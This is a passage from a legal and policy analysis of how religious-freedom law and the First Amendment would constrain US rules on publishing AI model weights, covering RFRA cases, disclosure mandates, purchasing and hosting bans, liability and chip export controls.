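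The Supreme Court may soon say more about how much discretion officials can have before a rule falls outside *Smith*. Colorado pays for preschool places at public and private schools, but excludes Catholic preschools that admit only families who support Catholic beliefs, including those on sex and gender. The schools argue that the state lets other preschools favour certain groups, such as children with disabilities or from poor families. On April 20, 2026, the Court agreed to hear two of the three questions in their petition, *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy*. One is whether believers must show that officials have unlimited discretion, or that the rule exempts identical secular conduct, to avoid *Smith*. The Court declined to consider the third question, whether to overrule *Smith*.

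According to the Associated Press report *Supreme Court hears challenge to Catholic preschools' exclusion from Colo.-funded program* (2026), Justice Sotomayor defended the existing rule as "a clear line" at the November 3 hearing, and the Trump administration's lawyer called the law "a mess". CBS News predicted a likely win for the schools in its headline, *Supreme Court seems likely to side with Catholic preschools*. If the schools win on broad grounds, a rule restricting the publication of model weights could face strict scrutiny whenever a believer challenges it, even if the rule has only a few exceptions.

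That would still not guarantee an exemption. In *Fulton*, the Court then asked whether the city had a compelling interest in refusing an exception to this particular agency, and found none. Somebody who wanted to publish a dangerous model could show that *Smith* did not apply and still lose if the government had a compelling interest in refusing them an exception.

### Which rules RFRA covers

Congress passed RFRA in response to *Smith*. Under the U.S. Code's *Religious Freedom Restoration* chapter, the statute applies to all federal law and its implementation, so it covers export regulations and is-informed letters as well as acts of Congress. It also covers any religious exercise, including practices that a religion doesn't require or consider central, so the congregation would not have to show that its religion requires it to publish software.

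RFRA also has a procedural advantage. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual lawsuits against agencies, but RFRA creates its own right to sue and can serve as a defence to prosecution. In *Tanzin v. Tanvir* (2020), the Supreme Court allowed RFRA claims for damages against individual federal officials. A congregation that received a letter like the one Anthropic got in June 2026 could therefore bring a statutory claim that an ordinary developer could not.

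Congress can remove this protection by stating in a law on model weights that RFRA does not apply, since RFRA covers later federal statutes unless they expressly exclude it. The congregation could then rely only on the Free Exercise Clause. An agency could not exclude RFRA by regulation or letter.

RFRA does not apply to the states, because the Supreme Court held in *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997) that Congress had no power to impose it on them. More than half the states now have their own versions, but California, where many AI developers are based, does not. If California banned the publication of certain weights, a congregation there would have to rely on *Smith*'s exceptions or the state constitution, while a congregation in Texas could challenge a similar state ban under Texas's version of RFRA.

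### Would a ban be a substantial burden?

The congregation would first have to prove that the rule substantially burdens its religious exercise. A threat of punishment is the clearest kind of burden. The owners of Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, objected to a federal rule that made them pay for employees' health insurance covering contraceptives they believed could destroy an embryo. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court found a substantial burden because disobeying could have cost the company about $475 million a year. The penalties for violating export rules include prison, so a licence requirement that stopped the congregation from publishing would probably be a substantial burden too.

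The government could answer that the members remain free to print their scriptures or to run a chatbot on their own server. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015), under a related statute that protects prisoners and uses the same test. Gregory Holt, a Muslim prisoner in Arkansas, wanted to grow a half-inch beard. The prison pointed out that he already had a prayer rug, a special diet and religious holidays. The Court unanimously held that it had to consider whether the rule burdened his ability to grow a beard, regardless of what other religious practices he could follow.

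How much the rule burdens the congregation's religion depends on exactly what the congregation believes. If it believes only that it must teach, and a small model that the rule doesn't cover would teach just as well, the burden may be slight. If it believes that it must publish this particular model, the alternatives are largely irrelevant to the burden under *Holt*.

Lower courts do not always follow this approach. In a dispute over a park in San Antonio, leaders of the Lipan Native American Church say that certain ceremonies must take place at one bend of the river, among particular trees and nesting cormorants. A federal appeals court found that the city's building plans did not substantially burden their religious practice, partly because other areas of the park would stay open. The Religious Freedom Institute, an advocacy group, argued in an August 2026 brief that judges may test whether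 a belief is sincere but may not choose a substitute for the practice. The appeals court's reasoning would make it easier for the government to tell the congregation to use another model.

### The Apache Stronghold litigation

The biggest recent defeat for RFRA claimants concerns Oak Flat in Arizona, where Western Apaches have held ceremonies for centuries. In 2014 Congress ordered the Forest Service to trade the land to Resolution Copper, a mining company, for other land. The mine will destroy the site. Apache Stronghold sued, and in 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against it six to five.

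The majority relied on *Lyng* (1988), in which the Supreme Court let the government build a road through land sacred to several tribes. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the government does not substantially burden religion when it disposes of its own property, as long as it does not coerce, penalise or discriminate against believers, or deny them benefits that other citizens have. *Divided Ninth Circuit Rejects Apache Religious Challenge to Mine Development*, from Notre Dame Law School's Religious Liberty Clinic, criticises the ruling because the ceremonies cannot take place anywhere else. The criticism is hard to answer, since destroying a sacred place stops a practice more completely than most fines do.

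The Supreme Court refused to hear *Apache Stronghold v. United States* in May 2025. Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justice Thomas (Gorsuch, 2025). Apache Stronghold asked the Court to reconsider in light of *Mahmoud*, but the Court refused again in October.

On March 13, 2026, the Ninth Circuit rejected other Apaches' claims in a separate suit because its earlier decision bound it. The judges acknowledged "grave harms to Native religious practice". On March 19 the Supreme Court denied an emergency request to stop the transfer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Denies Bid to Stop Copper Mine Land Transfer* (2026), and the company soon received the land. Krol's *9th Circuit rejects Oak Flat rehearing* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in September. Apache Stronghold's lawyer says in The Dialog's *Apache Stronghold continues effort to protect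 sacred Arizona site* that the group's original case is back in the trial court.

These rulings would do little harm to the congregation's claim. A ban on publishing weights coerces people who want to use their own computers and files, and even the Ninth Circuit recognises that kind of burden. The rulings would matter more if the restriction concerned government property. If a federal laboratory had trained the model and refused to release the weights, a group that considered the model sacred would be in much the same position as the Apaches, because it would be asking the government to use its own property in a way that suited the group's religion.

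### Weights and sacramental tea

Once a claimant proves a substantial burden, the government has to justify applying the rule "to the person". The most important case on that phrase is the Supreme Court's *Gonzales v. O Centro Espirita Beneficente Uniao do Vegetal* (2006). O Centro is a religious group from Brazil whose members receive communion by drinking hoasca, a tea that contains the hallucinogen DMT. The government conceded that the practice was sincere but still wanted to stop it because federal law bans DMT.

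The government argued that Congress had classified DMT as highly dangerous and that the drug laws could not work with religious exceptions. Chief Justice Roberts answered, in an opinion reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*, that Congress had never considered "the circumscribed, sacramental use of hoasca", a tea containing DMT, by O Centro. The government already let hundreds of thousands of Native Americans use peyote, which raised the same general concerns, so it was hard to see why about 130 members of O Centro could not drink their tea. Dorf (2006) explains in *The Supreme Court's Unanimous Decision Recognizing a Religious Right* that the government had to show that an exception would undermine its aims.

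The trial judge had found the evidence about health risks evenly balanced, and the evidence about whether the tea would reach other users nearly so. The government lost because it carries the burden of proof, and balanced evidence does not meet that burden.

The congregation would want to use *O Centro* in the same way. It would argue that its members are peaceful, that they ask the model about the Psalms, and that their use endangers no one. Even if all of this were true, it would not address the government's main concern, which is what other people would do with the file.

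| | Tea in *O Centro* | Weights on a public website |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | About 130 members | Anyone with an internet connection |
| What happens to the general ban | It still applies to everyone else | It no longer keeps this model from anybody |
| What a judge can control | Imports, storage and who handles the tea | Almost nothing after the first downloads |
| If the government wins on appeal | It can stop the next shipment | It cannot recall the copies |

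Exempting the tea created a risk that outsiders would get the drug as a side effect, whereas the purpose of publishing weights is to reach outsiders. RFRA requires a judge to look closely at the particular claimant, so the judge would have to consider that this one plans to give the model to strangers.

The Court in *O Centro* also accepted that some programmes cannot tolerate exceptions, citing *United States v. Lee* (1982), in which an Amish employer lost his claim to an exemption from social security taxes because the system could not function if people could opt out for religious reasons. The government has an even simpler argument about weights, because a single exemption would defeat a ban on a particular model, whereas the tax system could survive one Amish employer who did not pay. In *Cutter v. Wilkinson* (2005), the Court said that judges applying the sister statute must take account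 of the burdens that an exemption places on other people. An exemption for a model that could help somebody start an epidemic would put other people at very serious risk.

### When the congregation could still win

The argument against an exemption depends on the model being dangerous, and RFRA requires the government to prove this about the congregation's particular model. In *O Centro*, the government could not rely on the general classification of DMT. It would likewise have difficulty relying on a general finding that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are dangerous. If the congregation's model had passed good safety tests, the government would need a reason to think that this model was a threat.

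A limit based on computing power is probably the easiest kind of rule to defend against a free-speech challenge, because it applies regardless of the content a model produces. But it may be the hardest to defend under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act (RFRA), since it also applies whether or not the particular model is harmful. A rule based on measured abilities would be easier to defend under RFRA because the government would already have evidence about each model the rule covered.

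The source of the congregation's model would also matter. If the congregation had retrained a model that anyone could already download, attackers would probably gain nothing new from its version, and an exemption would do little harm to the government's interests. If a company had privately shared an unpublished model with the congregation, retraining it on scripture would not reliably remove its ability to answer questions about viruses or hacking, and an attacker could download the religious version and ask about those subjects. The judge would need tests of the retrained model, because its religious purpose would be very weak evidence of what it could do.

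The congregation's case would also be stronger if the government made exceptions for other people. In *Holt*, the prison said that a half-inch beard could hide a razor blade, but it allowed quarter-inch beards for prisoners with skin conditions and did not forbid longer hair on the head. Most other prison systems allowed beards, and the Court expected the prison to explain why it could not do the same. If the government licensed universities to publish models with similar abilities, it would have to explain why the congregation's model was different.

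The government would probably get some deference on national security, even under RFRA. In 2022 the Supreme Court let the Navy consider vaccination status when deciding which SEALs to deploy, although SEALs with religious objections had won in the lower courts. But that case concerned orders to members of the armed forces, and a congregation is made up of civilians. In *Holt*, the Court also warned judges not to defer without question even to prison officials, who normally receive a lot of deference.

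### Narrower exemptions

A court could grant a limited exemption that stops short of letting the congregation publish the weights to the world. In *O Centro*, the trial judge let the group import its tea under federal permits but required it to keep the tea under the control of church authorities and warn members who might be especially vulnerable to its effects. A judge could look for similar conditions that let the congregation do most of what it wants.

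An exemption could let the congregation share the weights only with its members, on devices that the church controls. This is closest to the exemption for the tea, and missionaries could use the model offline. But one member could copy the file and put it online for everyone, whereas a stolen bottle of tea affects only a few people. For a congregation of 200, the government could reasonably ask for encryption and a record of every device, and it might still consider the risk too high if the model were very dangerous. The exemption would also have to cover transfers to foreign members and to missionaries abroad, which can count as exports.

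A smaller model would often be a better solution. Answering questions about scripture does not require the ability to design proteins or break into computers, so a small model retrained on the congregation's texts might do it well. The congregation could also start from a model whose developer had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. Either way, it could publish the weights to everyone, as its beliefs require, without giving attackers much help.

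The government might have to help pay to accommodate a religious claimant. In *Hobby Lobby*, the Supreme Court suggested that the government could have paid for the contraceptives itself, or extended to the company the arrangement it already had for religious non-profit organisations. By the same reasoning, a court might expect officials to test the congregation's model free of charge, or supply a filtered one, before refusing an exemption. Either would cost far less than the harm the government says it fears.

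These solutions would do less for the other two claimants. A group that considers one particular model sacred could not replace it with a smaller one. Sharing the model among members might satisfy the group, though, if its religion required only that believers have access. A believer who thinks that all knowledge must reach everyone would reject every limit that made an exemption safe. Although a publication ban conflicts most clearly with this person's beliefs, they would be the least likely of the three to win an exemption if the model is dangerous.

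## Which measures short of a publication ban would survive?

Limits on chip exports and on government purchases of AI models would almost certainly survive a constitutional challenge. Requirements to test models and disclose facts about them would probably survive too, as would liability for developers who recklessly release a dangerous model. A ban on downloading foreign models would probably fail. Although none of these measures stops an American developer from publishing weights, the government can also violate the First Amendment by forcing a company to speak, punishing it for what it has published, or keeping people from receiving its speech.

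### Testing and safety disclosure before release

Suppose Congress required developers to test whether large models can help people make biological weapons, and to post the results before publishing the weights. Running the tests is conduct, so Congress would need only a modest reason to require them, as it does for crash tests on cars. But posting the results is speech, and developers could object that the government was compelling them to speak. If Congress also required a passing score, the rule would become a threshold ban on publishing the weights of models that failed.

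Several states already require disclosure. California's S.B. 53 requires developers to publish a report before they deploy a frontier model (one of the largest and most capable). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with similar ones passed in New York and Illinois. Illinois also requires yearly outside audits. The law firm Akerman thinks legislators kept the law modest to avoid "constitutional and political landmines".

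The most lenient test for compelled disclosure comes from *Zauderer* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state discipline him for the omission. Under this test, the government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

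The Court narrowed this test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had made licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, post a notice that the state offered free or cheap abortions. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes how lower courts have extended this reasoning. The Ninth Circuit has rejected compulsory cancer warnings about two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the risk. In 2024 it also blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. A compulsory warning that a model could help terrorists would be open to the same objection as the cancer warnings.

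The first important ruling on an AI disclosure law came in March 2026, when a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend California's A.B. 2013. The law requires developers to post a summary of their training data. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Judge Bernal reasoned that the summaries are commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. He applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the *Zauderer* standard and warned that xAI still had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

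That court has since strongly hinted at where it would draw the line. On November 9, 2026, a divided panel ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the panel allowed the state to require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It applied intermediate scrutiny and credited studies that found such reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

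But the panel found two other duties likely unconstitutional under strict scrutiny. One made companies report emissions by their suppliers and customers, which the majority called "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain". The other made them publish assessments of their climate-related financial risks. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges objected that these assessments required companies to predict an uncertain future and make value-laden judgments on a contested subject. The decision is preliminary, and the losing side may seek further review.

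Under *Sanchez*, a state can more easily defend asking which tests a developer ran and how the model scored than asking how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, which calls for a forecast. S.B. 53's catastrophic-risk provisions fall somewhere between the two. California could argue that they ask developers to summarise assessments of their own products, and that helping someone make a pathogen is not a political topic.

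Open-weight developers could also argue that a duty to estimate the danger from a published model resembles the duty to report suppliers' emissions, because much of that danger depends on what strangers do with modified copies. A university that gives its model away could also argue that its report is not commercial speech. Bernal did not have to consider a free release by a non-profit, because xAI is a business.

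Sending the results only to an agency would not avoid the problem entirely. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to another California law that required online services to write reports on risks to children, even though the state had to keep those reports confidential. A requirement to disclose a short list of named tests and scores, that lets developers withhold dangerous details, has the best chance of surviving. It would not stop a developer from publishing a model that scored poorly.

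### Government purchases and grants

On October 19, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. Farrell (2026), in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*, reports that the order also covers services that other companies built with DeepSeek's technology. The department relied on a 2018 law about security risks in federal purchasing. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, points out that the order does not affect private computers or personal use.

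Courts give the government a lot of freedom to choose what runs on its own machines. In 2017 Congress barred federal agencies from using software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Kaspersky argued that this was a bill of attainder, a law by which legislators punish someone without a trial. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in 2018 because Congress was protecting government networks. In 2023 federal district judge Robert Pitman upheld Texas's ban on TikTok on state devices and networks. The ban stopped professors at public universities from studying TikTok on their work computers, but they could still do so on their own phones.

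The government would face a First Amendment problem if it used purchasing to punish an opinion. Keen Umbehr, who hauled rubbish for a Kansas county, said the county had ended his contract because he criticised its commissioners. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from this kind of retaliation. An agency therefore may not drop a supplier for campaigning for open weights, though it may reject a model over a security flaw.

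Conditions on grants are riskier than purchasing bans, and the result depends on whether they reach beyond the funded work. Suppose the National Science Foundation pays a university to train a model on condition that it keeps those weights private. That condition would probably survive under *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Court let the government bar the family-planning projects it funded from counselling patients about abortion. If the foundation instead refuses every grant to a university that publishes any powerful model, even one trained with private money, the condition looks much more like the one on HIV/AIDS groups that the Court struck down in 2013, because it controls what the university says outside the funded programme.

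The university could win that argument only if publishing weights is speech. In 2006, the Court let Congress condition law schools' funding on admitting military recruiters because Congress could have required them to do so directly. If Congress could ban the publication of weights directly, it could also make the ban a condition of a grant.

These measures do little about dangerous weights. A federal employee who can't use DeepSeek at work can download it at home, and an attacker can download it too. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that officials considered combining purchasing limits with cybersecurity warnings to discourage companies from using Chinese models. The government may warn the public freely, provided that it does not threaten companies that ignore the warning, but warnings are least likely to deter the people most worth stopping.

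### Hosting or using foreign models

A ban on a Chinese model could fall on cloud companies that offer it, businesses that use it, or anyone who downloads it.

A limit on business use is easiest to defend when it applies only to a specific dangerous task. If Congress forbade power companies to let a Chinese model control their equipment, the law would burden hardly anyone's speech. If it forbade all business use of Chinese models, the ban would also cover a newspaper that uses one to search leaked documents and a publisher that uses one to translate novels. Those companies could claim a burden on their own speech, and the government would have to explain why a rule limited to power companies was not enough.

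A download ban would be much harder to defend because it would punish people for receiving a file. It would apply to a historian who wants to see how a Chinese model describes Tiananmen Square, and to a security researcher looking for the flaws the government fears. Both could rely on *Lamont*, the case about foreign mail. The ban would also be hard to enforce without monitoring what people do on their own computers.

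The *TikTok* ruling supports the government most clearly on hosting. The law in that case barred app stores and internet hosting companies from distributing the app. The Supreme Court settled that Congress can make American companies stop carrying a foreign product that millions of people use to speak, if Congress has a good reason unrelated to what they say. The law set no penalty for users, so the Court did not decide whether Congress could punish them.

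A ban on DeepSeek's own app would closely resemble the TikTok law, because the app sends users' messages to a Chinese company. The ruling upholding that law gives less support to a ban on American cloud companies that run copies of DeepSeek's model, because the messages can stay in the United States. TikTok's owner could also keep the app available by selling it, but selling DeepSeek would not remove a security flaw from weights that are already public.

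A court might look for milder measures than a ban, as Judge Beeler in San Francisco did in September 2020 when she blocked President Trump's ban on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. She found that its users had raised serious First Amendment questions, because many Chinese Americans had no real substitute. She suggested barring WeChat from government devices instead. Users of Chinese AI models would have a weaker claim, since they can switch to many other models.

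The government could also copy its treatment of Kaspersky. In June 2024 the Commerce Department forbade the company to sell its antivirus software to Americans, but did not penalise people who kept using it. The department's power came partly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. If it used the same power against model weights, challengers would argue that weights are informational materials, which the Berman Amendment protects. An act of Congress would avoid that argument.

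A state would find any of these bans harder to defend. In November 2023 a federal judge blocked Montana's TikTok ban, partly because foreign policy belongs to the federal government.

A federal hosting ban would probably survive if the government presented specific evidence of a security flaw. The ban would make the largest models much less convenient to use in the United States, but it would not remove any copies from the internet or affect anyone abroad.

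### Liability for harm after release

Liability avoids the problem of prior restraint, because the developer can publish without getting permission first. But the First Amendment still limits damages. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama jury had awarded a city official $500,000 over a newspaper advertisement with minor errors. The Supreme Court threw out the award because the fear of such verdicts can silence people as effectively as a criminal law.

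The most useful precedent on dangerous information may be *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick and eat wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable, reasoning that product liability is meant for physical things and that authors would hesitate to share ideas if they were liable for every mistake. But it distinguished aeronautical charts, which pilots use more like a compass than a book, and suggested that software might be treated like the charts.

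A model can cause harm either as a product or as a source of information. If an AI agent misreads an instruction and deletes a hospital's records, a court could treat the model as a defective product because the software malfunctioned. If a model tells a murderer how to prepare a poison, the harm comes from information that a person understood and used, so the developer would have a good argument under *Winter* unless it intended to help criminals, as the publisher of the murder manual did.

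Congress would be on safer ground if it held developers liable only when they had been at fault, under a standard something like recklessness. A law that made developers liable for all harm, however careful they had been, could frighten them into publishing nothing, and a challenger would compare it to the law that punished booksellers for books they had not read. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state could not convict a man for threatening messages without showing that he was at least reckless about whether they would be taken as threats. A similar standard for weights could, for example, impose liability on a developer whose own tests showed that a model gave beginners substantial help with a weapon, and who published it anyway without trying to remove the ability. Criminal penalties should require at least this level of fault.

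Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk further by capping damages and protecting developers who pass recognised tests. That protection would also give developers a reason to test properly. Victims would still have to prove that the model contributed to their injury, which is difficult if the attacker also used textbooks, search engines and other models.

Some campaigners want courts to act before an injury occurs. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI business. AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026) describes the suit's aim as a freeze on models. Lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were sceptical about suing to prevent a disaster that has not happened. A court order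 against publishing a model would also be a prior restraint, so such a suit gives up liability's main constitutional advantage.

Liability might deter a rich American company more than any other measure here. It would have little effect on a Chinese laboratory with no assets in the United States, or on an anonymous volunteer who retrains someone else's model.

### Chips and computing power

The government can also limit who gets the hardware to train large models. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule restricts AI chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The chairman of the House committee on China welcomed the rule as a way to close gaps that China had used for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes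 Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

A free-speech challenge to an export rule on chips would almost certainly fail. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York authorities sought to close an adult bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent the closure, even though it would also stop the shop from selling books, because the state was acting against conduct unrelated to books. An export rule likewise applies to a chip whether the buyer wants to train a chatbot or forecast the weather.

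Challengers would have a stronger case against a rule that singled out speech, as Minnesota's tax on newspaper ink did. If Congress denied computing power only to developers who planned to publish their weights, a court would probably treat this as a limit on publication. A licence requirement for every very large training run in the United States, whether or not the developer planned to publish the weights, would be easier to defend. Developers would argue that training is a necessary step towards speaking, but a court could answer that factories and laboratories need permits too.

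State law can add protection. Montana's 2025 "right to compute" law requires state and local governments to meet something like strict scrutiny before they restrict private computing, but it does not bind the federal government.

Chip controls work before a dangerous model exists, a great advantage over the other measures, but they are slow and incomplete. Farrell notes that DeepSeek trained R1 with less powerful chips than some of its American rivals used. Export controls also do not limit developers in the United States, and retraining a published model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch.

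### Legal safety and control compared

The legally safest measures are not always the least effective. Chip controls are the safest of all and may do the most to limit who can build a dangerous model. A ban on downloads is the riskiest, yet it would leave the file online for the rest of the world. Purchasing bans are very safe but nearly useless against an attacker. Liability puts real pressure on American developers, though it is riskier in court than a purchasing ban.

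The pattern breaks down because a measure's legal risk rises as it gets closer to regulating what people say and read, while its effectiveness falls once the weights are public. The expectation is still right in one respect, because only a restriction on publication, and none of the five measures, can stop a developer who has the chips, has run the tests and is willing to risk a lawsuit.

The rankings below are rough judgments and assume that Congress drafts each measure narrowly. The exception is the measure on foreign models, which includes a ban on downloads.

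| Measure | Legal risk (1 = lowest) | Reduction in spread (1 = largest) | Biggest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on chips and computing power | 1 | 1 | Models that already exist, and developers who need fewer chips |
| Government purchasing bans and grant conditions | 2 | 5 | Everyone outside government programmes |
| Required testing and factual disclosure | 3 | 3 | A developer may publish despite a bad result |
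| Liability for reckless or intentional release | 4 | 2 | Foreign and anonymous developers |
| Bans on hosting, using or downloading foreign models | 5 | 4 | Copies abroad and on file-sharing networks |
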